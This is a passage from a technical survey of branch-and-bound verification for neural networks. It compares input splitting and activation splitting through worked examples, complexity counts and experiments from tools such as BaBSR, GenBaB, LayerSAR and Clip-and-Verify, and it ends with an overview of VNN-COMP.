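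The argument relies on piecewise linear activation functions. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) defines the networks it covers as those whose input region divides into polyhedra, with the network linear on each. This includes networks with ReLU and max-pooling but excludes those with sigmoid or tanh. A tanh neuron is still curved on both sides of a split, so further splits reduce its relaxation error but never eliminate it. For such functions, Ugare and colleagues regard activation splitting only as a way to make an incomplete verifier more precise.

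A tool for curved activations therefore needs another stopping rule. *BernBRS* (2026), a method for networks with polynomial activations, scores inputs and neurons together and splits whichever score highest. It confines each chosen neuron to a narrow central interval or to one of the ranges on either side. Nesting these restrictions produces at most $2p+1$ subproblems from $p$ neurons, so three neurons give at most 7 instead of $3^3 = 27$. The search ends when no subproblems remain or a preset budget runs out, and a final pass then classifies whatever is left.

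### Input splitting is complete up to a margin

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) states that branch and bound gives complete verifiers only for piecewise-linear activations. Ugare and colleagues report a weaker guarantee, δ-completeness, for input splitting with any activation function. The two statements are compatible, because a δ-complete verifier can leave a true property unproved if it holds by a margin of δ or less.

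*Optimization and Abstraction* (2019), which introduced the verifier Charon, proves the guarantee for classifiers, and the argument also applies to any scalar $h$. Charon runs the usual branch-and-bound procedure and uses gradients to search each box for a counterexample. This procedure alone might never stop, because a gradient search can miss the minimum however small the box becomes. Charon therefore stops at any input with $h(x) \le \delta$, for some small positive $\delta$. Such an input, called a $\delta$-counterexample, violates the property or comes within $\delta$ of violating it.

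The proof needs two assumptions:

- Every cut shrinks the diameter of the box, meaning the greatest distance between two of its points, by at least a fixed factor.
- The computed output range is at most $K$ times as wide as the diameter of the box, for some constant $K$.

After enough cuts, every box has a diameter below $\delta/K$, and the computed range of $h$ on each box is narrower than $\delta$. If that range lies above zero, the property holds on the box. If it doesn't, every input in the box has $h(x) \le \delta$, so any input the gradient search returns from the box satisfies this bound. In both cases, the box needs no further cuts.

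Interval arithmetic satisfies the assumption about output ranges, but whether the one about diameters holds depends on the splitting rule. Halving the longest side satisfies it, because with $d$ inputs each cut multiplies the diameter by at most $\sqrt{1 - 3/(4d)}$, or about 0.92 for five inputs. *Optimization and Abstraction* describes the assumption as easy to enforce by keeping the cut away from the edge of the box, but a rule that does this and always cuts the same input leaves the other sides at full length, and the diameter never falls below them. A rule based on gradients needs a safeguard, such as an occasional cut of the longest side.

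Even with the margin, a property reported as proved does hold, but a δ-counterexample to a tolerance property may be an input at which the property narrowly holds. The margin does no harm when the question is about an output range, because the engineer has to specify a precision anyway.

### A claim that halving never settles

Let $x$ lie between 0 and 1, and let the network subtract two identical neurons:

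$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac13), \qquad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac13), \qquad f = p - q.$$

The output is always zero, but a verifier that relaxes $p$ and $q$ separately loses the connection between them. On an interval from $a$ to $b$ with 1/3 inside it, the relaxation error is greatest at the kink, where the triangle allows $p$ to be positive while $q$ is zero. With $l = a - 1/3$ and $u = b - 1/3$, the upper bound on $f$ is

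$$\frac{-ul}{u-l} = \frac{(\tfrac13 - a)(b - \tfrac13)}{b-a},$$

which is 2/9 for the whole interval. Now halve it. Between 1/2 and 1 both neurons are on, and the bound is exactly zero. Between 0 and 1/2 the bound is 1/9. However often the verifier repeats this, the point 1/3 lies either one third or two thirds of the way along the interval that contains it, so the bound there is always $2w/9$, where $w$ is the interval's width.

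| Halvings | Interval containing 1/3 | Width $w$ | Upper bound on $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 1/4 to 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 1/4 to 3/8 | 1/8 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 5/16 to 3/8 | 1/16 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 5/16 to 11/32 | 1/32 | 0.007 |

Five halvings prove that $f \le 0.01$, with 11 bound computations in all. Halving never proves that $f \le 0$, because the cuts fall only on fractions whose denominators are powers of two. They never fall on 1/3, so one interval always has a positive bound. With Charon's modified test, a verifier would stop at once and report a δ-counterexample to the true claim that $f \le 0$, because every input is within δ of violating it.

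One activation split proves $f \le 0$. If $x \le 1/3$, then $p = 0$ and the relaxation keeps $q \ge 0$. If $x \ge 1/3$, then $p = x - 1/3$ and the relaxation keeps $q \ge x - 1/3$. In both cases $f \le 0$, after three bound computations. (This assumes exact arithmetic and a verifier that accepts a bound of exactly zero.)

Here the activation split is an input cut at a better place. *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version for networks with one hidden layer. Cutting the input region along the kink of each of the $n$ neurons gives up to $2^n$ parts, and solving the linear programming relaxation on each part gives the exact answer. These cuts follow the rows of the weight matrix, so with several inputs they usually run at an angle to the sides of the box, and ordinary input splitting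 can't reproduce them.

Solving $2^n$ linear programs is rarely practical, which raises the question of where to make a single cut. *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (2020) recommends the neuron with the largest

$$\max(0, c_i)\,\frac{-u_i l_i}{u_i - l_i},$$

where $c_i$ is the neuron's weight in the output to be maximised. This choice minimises a worst-case limit on the remaining error. In the example, $p$ scores 2/9 and $q$ scores zero because its weight is negative, so the rule picks $p$ and the error disappears. The rule can't always find the cut that reduces the actual error most, and no other efficient rule is likely to, since Anderson and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard.

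Two other approaches avoid the problem at 1/3. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a procedure that runs a solver with a time limit, halves the widest input if the solver times out, and allows more time for each half. If the inner solver is complete, the time limit eventually becomes long enough for it to decide the interval around 1/3 without further splits. The second approach is to use a better relaxation. The verifier by Ferrari and colleagues relaxes groups of neurons jointly, and an exact joint relaxation of $p$ and $q$ would keep them equal and prove the claim without any split.

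### Patterns, regions and boxes

A guarantee that the search ends is of little use if it takes too long. For activation splitting, the simplest worst-case count is the number of on/off patterns, which is $2^N$ for $N$ unstable neurons, or about $10^{15}$ for fifty.

With few inputs, most of these patterns are impossible. Each neuron in the first hidden layer has its kink along a straight line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane in general. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so at least one of the eight patterns of three neurons never occurs. By a standard result in geometry, $N$ neurons in one layer with $d$ inputs divide the input space into at most

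$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{N}{i}$$

regions, and the network is linear on each. For 50 neurons and five inputs the sum is 2,369,936. A verifier benefits from this smaller number only if it recognises impossible combinations and neurons whose state earlier splits have already settled. If it always does, its search tree has at most one leaf per region and needs fewer than 4.8 million bound computations.

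Input splitting has a different count. After $k$ halvings of each input there are $2^{kd}$ boxes, whatever the number of neurons.

| Worst-case count | 50 neurons, 5 inputs | 100 neurons, 5 inputs | 50 neurons, 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patterns | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ |
| Linear regions (one layer) | 2,369,936 | 79,375,496 | 13,432,735,556 |
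| Boxes after 5 halvings per input | 33,554,432 | 33,554,432 | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ |

Doubling the number of neurons multiplies the number of regions by about 33 and leaves the number of boxes unchanged, although a larger network may need more halvings to reach the same error. Doubling the number of inputs multiplies the number of boxes by 33 million. For an image with 784 pixels, halving every input once would produce $2^{784}$ boxes.

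However, a verifier has an exact answer once it has separated all the regions, whereas the boxes from five halvings leave an error of unknown size.

Depth greatly increases the number of regions. Within one region of the first layer, the inputs to the second layer are again linear functions of $x$, so the second layer can divide that region as finely as the first divided the whole space. For six layers of 50 neurons, the size of an ACAS Xu network, multiplying the layers' limits gives about $2 \times 10^{38}$ regions. This is far fewer than the $2 \times 10^{90}$ patterns of 300 neurons, but it is still no use for predicting how long a proof will take.

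### How the tolerance affects the amount of computation

In the one-input example, a margin of 0.01 took five halvings and a margin of zero could not be reached. To see how the margin matters with more inputs, suppose that each input has a range of length 1 and that the relaxation error on a box of width $w$ is at most $Kw$. Let $m$ be the margin, meaning the gap between the output's true extreme and the limit in the claim. A uniform grid of boxes proves the claim once $Kw \le m$, which takes about

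$$\left(\frac{K}{m}\right)^{d}$$

boxes. Halving the margin therefore multiplies the grid by $2^d$: by 2 for one input, by 32 for five and by 1,024 for ten.

For a tolerance property, the margin is $\tau$ minus the largest deviation from the reference value, so a small change in $\tau$ can change the margin a great deal. If the largest deviation is 0.9, a tolerance of 1 leaves a margin of 0.1, and a tolerance of 0.95 leaves 0.05. Tightening the tolerance by 5% thus halves the margin, which makes the grid for five inputs 32 times as large. An engineer who doesn't know the largest deviation can't predict this increase.

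Range queries have the same problem. If the engineer tightens the precision of a maximum from 0.01 to 0.001, the last thresholds may be ten times closer to the true maximum, and a uniform grid over five inputs would then need up to 100,000 times as many boxes.

This is a worst-case derivation, and adaptive splitting can do much better. Boxes can stay large where the output is far from its limit and, in a ReLU network, where no neuron has a kink, because the relaxation there is exact. The kinks occupy one dimension fewer than the input space, so even if all of them mattered, halving the width would multiply the number of boxes that still need cutting by about $2^{d-1}$ instead of $2^d$. For one input that factor is 1, which matches the example, where a margin of one millionth takes 18 halvings and 37 bound computations. A uniform grid of the same width has 262,144 intervals.

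Smooth activation functions can also help input splitting. The gap between a smooth curve and a close straight-line approximation shrinks with the square of the interval's width. If the verifier carries linear bounds through all the layers, halving the margin then multiplies the number of boxes in a uniform grid by about $2^{d/2}$ for $d$ inputs, or 5.7 for five inputs. So although activation splitting can't give a complete answer for tanh networks, tanh may suit input splitting better than ReLU does when margins are small.

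The number of activation splits a proof can need has a maximum that doesn't depend on the margin. In the earlier example with 100 copies of each neuron, a verifier that didn't update the other neurons' limits needed 40 splits to prove a limit of 1.2. It would need 70 to prove a limit of 1.1 and 100 to prove a limit of 1. Because 1 is the true maximum, no correct limit would need more than 100 splits.

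### LayerSAR's limit on the depth of the search

A verifier can also cut the input region where neurons change state, which combines properties of both kinds of split. *Efficient Complete Verification of Neural Networks via Layer-wised Splitting and Refinement* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) does this in a tool called LayerSAR and proves that if $M$ neurons are unstable after the first bound computation, no branch of the search tree has more than $M$ splits.

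LayerSAR always splits a neuron in the earliest layer that contains an unstable one. All neurons in earlier layers have fixed states, so the split neuron's input $z$ is an exact linear function of the network's inputs. The conditions $z \le 0$ and $z > 0$ are therefore linear constraints on the inputs, and each fixes the neuron's state. Every split reduces the number of unstable neurons by at least one, and when none remain, LayerSAR can decide the property exactly. It also occasionally uses linear programs to shrink the input box to the part that satisfies the constraints, which may fix the states of other neurons.

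Yin and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong with a different order. The network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two neurons in sequence,

$$s_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad s_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(4s_1 - 1),$$

and the task is to prove $s_2 \ge (4x-1)/2$. Suppose the tool starts with $s_2$. Because $s_1$ is still unstable, the tool has only relaxed limits on the input to $s_2$, and the upper one is $2x + 1$. Cutting where this limit is zero, at $x = -1/2$, leaves $s_2$ unstable on the right-hand side. A further cut at $x = 0$ settles $s_1$, but between 0 and 1 the input to $s_2$ still runs from −1 to 3 and the property remains unproved. Both neurons have had their split. Starting with $s_1$ instead gives the exact input $4x - 1$ for every $x \ge 0$, and a cut at $x = 1/4$ finishes the proof.

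The order matters in LayerSAR because its framework turns each split into a constraint on the inputs. β-CROWN records the state of the split neuron, so it can split neurons in any order and still needs at most $N$ splits along a branch. LayerSAR's theorem adds a limit on the number of splits for methods that divide the input space. Yin and colleagues note that repeated halving and gradient-guided input splitting have no such limit. For the claim $f \le 0$, for example, halving goes on forever.

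A limit on depth is much weaker than a limit on the number of subproblems. A tree of depth 20 can have about a million leaves, and one of depth 300 can have $2^{300}$. LayerSAR splits the unstable neuron with the widest range of inputs in the current layer, but the theorem would also hold if it chose among that layer's unstable neurons at random.

### What worst-case counts can't predict

All splitting rules of a given kind have the same worst-case count, but they produce very different search trees. Rubies-Royo and colleagues compared two rules on ACAS Xu, both of which only halved inputs. The gradient rule needed more than twice as many nodes as the shadow-price rule on one property, and the reverse was true on another. No formula in $N$, $d$ and $k$ can account for this difference, because it depends on where the relaxation error lies in a particular network.

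The counts also don't reflect how tight each bound is. Ferrari and colleagues observe that individual splits have less effect in larger networks, which have more unstable neurons, and that tighter relaxations greatly reduce the number of subproblems. But a tighter bound usually takes more computation, so a verifier that explores a thousand subproblems can be slower than one that explores a million. Anderson and colleagues also warn that splitting in a direction that hardly affects the output can leave the bound unchanged.

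## Controlled experiments comparing and combining the splits

Worst-case counts favour input splitting for networks with few inputs and activation splitting for networks with many, but they don't establish which works better on a trained network. An experiment that changed only the split could test this, but it is hard to arrange because a new verifier usually has new bounds as well as a new splitting rule.

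### Input and ReLU splitting in 2020

Bunel and colleagues compared the two kinds of split on six test sets. Each verifier ran on one processor core with 20 GB of memory. The time limit was two hours per property, except on the two sets of larger image networks, where it was one hour.

| Test set | Properties | Inputs | Hidden neurons | What the network computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CollisionDetection | 500 | 6 | 59, plus max-pooling | whether two vehicles will collide |
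| ACAS Xu | 188 | 5 | 300 | five advisory scores |
| PCAMNIST | 27 | 5 to 784 | 40 to 400 | whether a digit is odd or even |
| TwinStream | 81 | 5 to 25 | 2 to 5 small layers | a constant, from random weights |
| Reduced robust MNIST | 1,200 | 784 | 1,226 | which digit an image shows |
| Robust MNIST | 1,000 | 784 | 4,804 | which digit an image shows |

Only the ACAS Xu networks were trained to reproduce numerical values. TwinStream networks also have a continuous output, but they were not trained. PCAMNIST networks have a single output that compares the scores for "odd" and "even".

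The cleanest evidence comes from two simple verifiers, BaB and reluBaB, that differ only in how they split. BaB halves the longest side of the input box, while reluBaB splits the first unstable neuron it finds, starting from the first layer. After each split, both recompute the limits of every neuron with linear programs, get the final bound from another linear program, and look for counterexamples by random sampling. They performed almost equally well on ACAS Xu, and Bunel and colleagues concluded that ReLU splitting contributes little when a network has few inputs. Their times per subproblem were also similar, with BaB taking 2.11 seconds and reluBaB 1.69 on a subset of 20 properties. On CollisionDetection, reluBaB was much slower than the other verifiers, most of which solved every property in about ten seconds.

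The choice of which input to cut mattered more. BaBSB, which estimates the effect of each possible cut before making one, solved 98.40% of the ACAS Xu properties within an hour and visited about a tenth as many subproblems as BaB. Reluplex, which splits ReLUs, solved 79.26% in two hours. BaBSB reached the same percentage roughly a hundred times faster.

The gap between 98.40% and 79.26% does not measure the advantage of input splitting alone, because Reluplex also uses a looser relaxation and a different, probably slower, linear programming solver. Planet makes the same ReLU splits as reluBaB and uses the same relaxation, yet reluBaB did much better because it tightens the neurons' limits after every split. In this test, Bunel and colleagues also left out BaBSR, their neuron-scoring rule and the best rule for ReLU splitting, because they had paired it with rough neuron limits that suit larger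 networks.

### Why later work turned to ReLU splitting

BaBSR did well on the image networks. Bunel and colleagues first tested easy properties, which a mixed-integer solver (MIPplanet) could settle within 100 seconds. Planet, Reluplex, reluBaB and Neurify, another ReLU splitter, solved none of them in that time. BaBSB solved some, but far fewer than MIPplanet. Only BaBSR and ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, did about as well as MIPplanet.

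BaBSR clearly beat MIPplanet on the full set of properties for the larger network. On the smaller network, it was faster for easy properties but fell slightly behind on the hardest. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's scores become unreliable after many splits.

They give two reasons for preferring ReLU splits in large networks. First, BaBSB takes a long time to choose an input split, since it must compute 1,568 quick bounds for a 784-pixel image. Second, inputs make up only a small share of the places where a verifier could split. The second reason is unconvincing because it applies equally to ACAS Xu, where input splitting did very well.

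The image results also don't separate the effect of the split from the effect of the bounds. BaBSB recomputes the neurons' limits with linear programs, each of which takes more than two seconds on the larger network, while BaBSR uses rough limits that are quicker to compute. reluBaB, which splits ReLUs but uses the tight limits, solved no properties, whereas BaBSB solved some by splitting inputs. Quick bounds and a quick scoring rule therefore explain a good part of BaBSR's success. The case against halving hundreds of pixels still stands, but it rests more on the exponential number of boxes than on this experiment.

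### Input dimension on its own, and networks with twins

Bunel and colleagues designed PCAMNIST so that the number of inputs could vary independently of the size of the network. The inputs are the leading principal components of a digit image, which are the weighted sums of pixels that capture the most variation between images, so the same task can have as few as 5 inputs or as many as 784. The base problem has 10 inputs, four layers of 25 neurons, and a property that holds with a margin of 1,000. The experiments changed one of these quantities at a time.

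Verification was slower with more inputs, wider layers or smaller margins. Almost all verifiers followed the same trend, and Bunel and colleagues identify no number of inputs at which ReLU splitting overtakes input splitting. The experiment also didn't fully isolate the effect of input count, because each count needed a newly trained network. Test accuracy rose from 87.3% with 5 inputs to 98.6% with 784, so the learned function changed too. Bunel and colleagues also warn against generalising from 27 problems.

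The TwinStream results contradict the rule of thumb that input splitting is the better choice when a network has few inputs. Each network contains two identical copies of a smaller random network, subtracts one copy's output from the other's, and adds a positive constant $m$. The output is therefore always $m$, and the task is to prove that it is positive. This is a larger version of the earlier example $f = p - q$, in which two neurons cancel. Input splitting must keep cutting each box until its relaxation error falls below $m$, and many boxes may contain a kink.

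With 5 to 25 inputs, MIPplanet did best and the two input splitters did worst. BaBSR and reluBaB also did poorly. BaBSR scores each neuron as if splitting it left the others unchanged, but splitting a neuron also determines the state of its twin. reluBaB spent too much time solving linear programs. BaBSRL, a compromise that updates only one layer with linear programs, beat both of them.

Bunel and colleagues recommend ReLU splitting wherever neurons in the same layer are strongly correlated, even in small networks. It is unclear how often trained regression networks have such correlations, since Bunel and colleagues chose this structure deliberately and concede that random weights may not resemble real ones. A similar structure arises in global robustness verification, which compares two copies of the network, although the copies receive different inputs.

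### Splitting curves and products: GenBaB

Research after 2020 concentrated on ReLU and left out many regression models, whose activations may be smooth and whose properties may involve products or sines. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends activation splitting to these functions. Its method, GenBaB, is part of α,β-CROWN.

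A ReLU has one obvious splitting point, its kink at zero. A curve has none, so GenBaB has to choose. For a neuron whose input $z$ runs from $l$ to $u$, it looks for the point $p$ that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides:

$$\int_l^p \left(\text{upper}_1(z) - \text{lower}_1(z)\right)dz \;+\; \int_p^u \left(\text{upper}_2(z) - \text{lower}_2(z)\right)dz.$$

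The midpoint can be a poor place to split. For example, the exponential function between 0 and 4 can be bounded above by a chord and below by the tangent at the middle of the interval. The area between these two lines is about 81.6. Splitting at 2 reduces it to 24.8, while splitting at 2.6 reduces it to 18.9, because the curve bends most on the right.

GenBaB solves this problem in advance for a grid of values of $l$ and $u$ and stores the answers in a table, so that it doesn't have to solve it thousands of times during a proof. During verification it looks up the nearest pair, and if the stored point is unusable, it uses the midpoint instead. The table is prepared once per network, which took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and about 760 seconds for an LSTM (a recurrent network with several kinds of nonlinearity).

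Products work in much the same way. Let $x$ and $y$ have ranges of width $w_x$ and $w_y$, and write $x = l_x + w_x s$ and $y = l_y + w_y t$ with $s$ and $t$ between 0 and 1. Then

$$xy = l_x l_y + l_x w_y t + l_y w_x s + w_x w_y\, st.$$

Only the last term is nonlinear, so the relaxation error is proportional to $w_x w_y$, and halving the range of either factor halves the error. GenBaB splits the range of a quantity rather than an operation. In an LSTM, one quantity can enter both a product and a tanh, and splitting its range once then tightens both relaxations.

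GenBaB chooses which neuron to split using a rule called bound propagation with shortcuts (BBPS). The first bound computation produces linear upper and lower bounds on every neuron in terms of the network's inputs, and GenBaB stores them. To score a possible split, it recomputes the relaxation of the operations directly after the neuron, substitutes the stored bounds, and minimises the result over the input box. Using the stored bounds lets it skip all the layers between the neuron and the inputs. BaBSR stops its estimate at the split neuron and drops some linear terms, which makes it faster but less accurate.

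Shi and colleagues tested these components one by one on classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs. They removed the properties that a simple bound could prove and those for which an attack found a counterexample, kept at most 100 per network, and allowed 300 seconds for each. For networks with four layers of 100 neurons, the numbers of proved properties were:

| Activation | No splitting | Midpoint, BaBSR-style score | Midpoint, BBPS | Stored points, BBPS |
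|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GeLU | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |

Most of the gain comes from the choice of which neuron to split, and the choice of split point helps noticeably only for sine and GeLU. With the older scores, splitting would have looked nearly useless for the sine network. A comparison of input and activation splitting could mislead in the same way if one of them used a weak rule for choosing splits.

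### The power-flow experiment

AC optimal power flow is the problem of deciding how much each power plant should generate so that the grid meets demand within its physical limits. Shi and colleagues used 23 properties from VNN-COMP for this problem. The network takes power demands as inputs and returns an operating plan for the plants, and each property requires the plan to satisfy constraints such as generation limits and power balance.

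These constraints contain sines, squares and products, so a fixed linear inequality on the outputs can't express them. GenBaB treats the network and the constraint formulas as one computation and can split at any nonlinear step in it. Shi and colleagues write that no earlier work supported this problem.

| What the verifier splits | Rule for choosing | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 16 |
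| ReLUs only | FSB | 18 |
| ReLUs only | BBPS | 21 |
| All nonlinear steps | BBPS | 22 |

The remaining property is false, so at most 22 can be proved. Replacing the older FSB rule with BBPS led to three more proofs, and allowing splits on the other functions led to one more. One property out of 23 is weak evidence, but vision transformers for image classification show the same pattern. On the smallest one, ReLU splits raised the number of proofs from 1 to 47, and splits on products, quotients and exponentials added two more.

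All four rows use the same bounds and verifier, so this is one of the better-controlled tests on a network with continuous outputs. However, it compares activation splits only with each other, not with splits of the power demand ranges.

### Clipping away what a bound has already proved

After splitting a problem, a verifier usually either discards a subproblem whole or divides it again. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) makes use of the part of a subproblem that a bound did prove, even when the bound fails on the whole.

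The saturating sum, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$ with $s = x_1 + x_2$, shows how. The claim is again $f \le 1.2$. If the verifier uses zero as the lower line for the second neuron, its linear upper bound is

$$f \le \frac{s+2}{2}.$$

This reaches 2 at a corner of the square, so it does not prove the claim. But it is below 1.2 wherever $s < 0.4$, so any counterexample must satisfy $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0.4$.

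The quicker method, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box to fit this constraint. Since $x_2$ is at most 1, $x_1$ must be at least −0.6, and likewise for $x_2$. On the smaller square, the minimum of $s$ is −1.2 instead of −2, and the triangle relaxation's bound falls from 1.5 to 1.375. Complete clipping uses the constraint to tighten each neuron's limits directly. The lower limit on $s$ becomes 0.4, so the first neuron is on, and the triangle relaxation then gives $f \le 1$, which proves the claim without any split.

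(The tightest line isn't always the most useful one here. A lower line with slope 1/2 gives the better bound $f \le 1.5$, but that bound is constant over the square, so clipping can't remove anything.)

Complete clipping has to minimise a linear function $a^\top x + c$ over a box subject to a constraint $g^\top x + h \le 0$. If the box has centre $\hat{x}$ and half-widths $\epsilon_i$, Zhou and colleagues show that the answer is

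$$\max_{\beta \ge 0}\ \left[(a + \beta g)^\top \hat{x} - \sum_i |a_i + \beta g_i|\,\epsilon_i + c + \beta h\right].$$

The multiplier $\beta$ works as it does in β-CROWN. The expression in brackets is piecewise linear in $\beta$, with breakpoints where some $a_i + \beta g_i$ is zero. The verifier sorts these breakpoints and picks the one where the slope changes from positive to negative. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time, which always gives a valid bound but not always the best one. In the reported test, a round of these calculations took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while a commercial linear programming solver limited to ten iterations took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy.

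Relaxed clipping weakens quickly as inputs are added. If the saturating sum has three inputs, the first bound leaves $s \ge -0.6$, but the other two inputs can together contribute up to 2, so no input's range shrinks. Complete clipping still raises the lower limit of $s$ from −3 to −0.6, and a second round proves the claim. With 100 inputs, complete clipping would need 58 rounds if the verifier kept the same zero line, while one activation split at $s = 0$ is enough. Clipping therefore complements splitting but can't generally replace it.

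Activation splits supply constraints as well. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the network is

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 7x_2 + 6) - \mathrm{ReLU}(5x_1 - x_2 - 7),$$

with $x_1$ between −1 and 2, $x_2$ between −2 and 1, and the task is to prove $f \ge 0$. The first bound is about −3.17. Suppose the verifier examines the case in which the first neuron is off, so $x_1 - 7x_2 + 6 \le 0$. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box and raises the bound to −2. Complete clipping finds that the second neuron's input is at most −3 in this case, so both neurons are off and $f = 0$. For neurons in deeper layers, the verifier uses their linear limits to turn a split into a constraint on the inputs.

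In activation splitting, verifiers often keep the neuron limits from their first pass because recomputing them takes too long. Updating the stored limits on a clipped box addresses this old weakness. On one network with layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, Zhou and colleagues report that the update takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for recomputing all the limits.

### Subproblems and time on lsnc, ACAS Xu and nn4sys

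Zhou and colleagues ran input splitting on three VNN-COMP benchmarks. The lsnc properties concern the stability of neural controllers, and nn4sys contains networks for tasks inside computer systems. The middle row for each benchmark shows relaxed clipping applied after the split, so each half uses the constraint separately. The last column is the total time divided by the number of subproblems, so it is only a rough average.

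| Benchmark | Clipping | Subproblems | Total time (s) | Verified | Time per subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | none | 142,293,985 | 115.27 | 40 | 0.8 µs |
| | relaxed | 66,412,652 | 98.42 | 40 | 1.5 µs |
| | complete | 5,334,421 | 84.30 | 40 | 15.8 µs |
| ACAS Xu | none | 7,154,387 | 280.51 | 138 | 39 µs |
| | relaxed | 2,557,715 | 150.25 | 139 | 59 µs |
| | complete | 1,533,068 | 168.57 | 139 | 110 µs |
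| nn4sys | none | 4,440,252 | 1,580.66 | 194 | 356 µs |
| | relaxed | 2,300,894 | 1,166.08 | 194 | 507 µs |
| | complete | 2,141,288 | 2,846.06 | 194 | 1,329 µs |

On nn4sys, complete clipping cuts the number of subproblems by more than half but takes 80% longer than no clipping. Relaxed clipping achieves nearly all of that reduction. Switching from relaxed to complete clipping removes another 7% of the subproblems but takes 2.4 times as long, and the verifier proves the same 194 properties with either. On lsnc, complete clipping takes about ten times as long per subproblem as relaxed clipping, but there are one-twelfth as many subproblems, so the total time falls.

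The times without clipping may come from VNN-COMP 2024, because Zhou and colleagues mark that row with a symbol that denotes VNN-COMP 2024 results under another table. It is therefore safer to compare the two clipping methods with each other than with that row.

Whether more tightening saves time depends on the network. In a separate test on lsnc, raising the share of clipped neurons from none to all steadily cut the time from 13.37 to 7.66 seconds. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with ReLU splitting, clipping every neuron reduced the average number of subproblems from 6,109 to 1,882 but nearly doubled the average time, from 4.20 to 8.23 seconds, and one property timed out.

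The savings on ACAS Xu come from a few hard cases. For most properties, clipping made hardly any difference, with average times of 1.03 seconds without it and 1.10 seconds with complete clipping. Verification of one property timed out without clipping and took 6.9 seconds with complete clipping.

Three stability problems for controllers were far harder, and each had a time limit of three days. Without clipping, the verifier solved none of them. For a drone that moves in a vertical plane, a problem with six inputs, relaxed clipping took about 58 hours. Complete clipping took about 22 hours and processed 1.1 billion subproblems. Only complete clipping solved the version with a larger region, in about 29 hours. Input splitting can therefore settle hard questions about small networks in about a day, but even six inputs can produce a billion subproblems.

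Zhou and colleagues also tested activation splitting, on image classifiers. Adding clipping to β-CROWN raised the number of properties it proved from 20 to 22 on one benchmark, 119 to 126 on another and 135 to 140 on a third, so clipping helps with either kind of split. But they tested the two kinds of split on different benchmarks, so their results don't show which would have been better on lsnc or nn4sys.

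### Oblique cuts and simultaneous splits

Hjort and Rezine (2026) make input splits more like activation splits by dividing the input space along oblique planes, chosen to make neurons linear. For a single neuron in the first layer, such a cut is the same as an activation split. The potential gain is larger when many neurons have kinks in nearly the same place, because one cut can then make most of them linear.

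The pieces are then no longer boxes, so the verifier must either bound the output with linear programs or multipliers, or enclose each piece in a box and lose some of the benefit. Relaxed and complete clipping involve the same choice.

CORA, a verifier based on reachability analysis, splits inputs and neurons simultaneously. Halving one input and splitting one neuron in the same step gives four subproblems. This saves bound computations if both halves from one split would have needed the other split anyway. If one split would have been enough, as in the saturating sum, the verifier computes four bounds instead of two. The extra computation may matter little on a graphics processor, which handles many subproblems at once.

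### The comparison that is missing

These experiments give some support for using input splitting on regression networks with five or six inputs, provided that the verifier chooses the cuts well. However, the TwinStream results show that a small number of inputs isn't enough to decide which split to use. For networks with smooth activations or nonlinear constraints on the output, activation splitting is now possible and can prove much more than computing bounds once without splitting.

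None of this measures how much the split contributes. That would require changing only the split while keeping the same regression networks, bounds and hardware. The test of BaB against reluBaB on ACAS Xu comes closest, but both verifiers used naive splitting rules, and both solved linear programs at every step, which today's fast verifiers avoid. Nearly all of the ACAS Xu properties concern the order of the scores, so the test hardly covers tolerance properties or output ranges.

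Keeping the bounds the same for both kinds of split is difficult. Ordinary bound propagation tightens the neurons' bounds far more after an input split than after an activation split, so using it for both would favour input splitting. Recomputing all the bounds with linear programs removes that bias but makes each subproblem so slow that the results are a poor guide to how current tools perform. Complete clipping is a compromise, because it can tighten the neurons' bounds after either kind of split and already runs inside α,β-CROWN.

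A useful set of networks would also vary the number of inputs while keeping the number of neurons fixed, and then do the reverse. Each property should be tested at several tolerances, because a small margin can multiply the number of boxes without raising the maximum number of activation splits. PCAMNIST had most of this design in 2020, with networks that distinguish odd digits from even ones.

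## What verification competitions show

Competitions run many verifiers on the same problems, on machines operated by the organisers rather than the developers, but they don't isolate the effect of the split either. VNN-COMP covers neural networks on their own. ARCH-COMP, a competition for verifying physical systems and the software that controls them, has a category for networks that act as controllers in a feedback loop.

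### How VNN-COMP works

An instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which should add up to at most six hours. In 2026, two benchmarks with continuous outputs exceeded this total, linearizenn with 15 hours and ml4acopf with 11.5. Networks use ONNX, a common file format, and properties use VNN-LIB. Each team picks one of three Amazon cloud machines of about equal cost. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools ran on a machine with a graphics processor.

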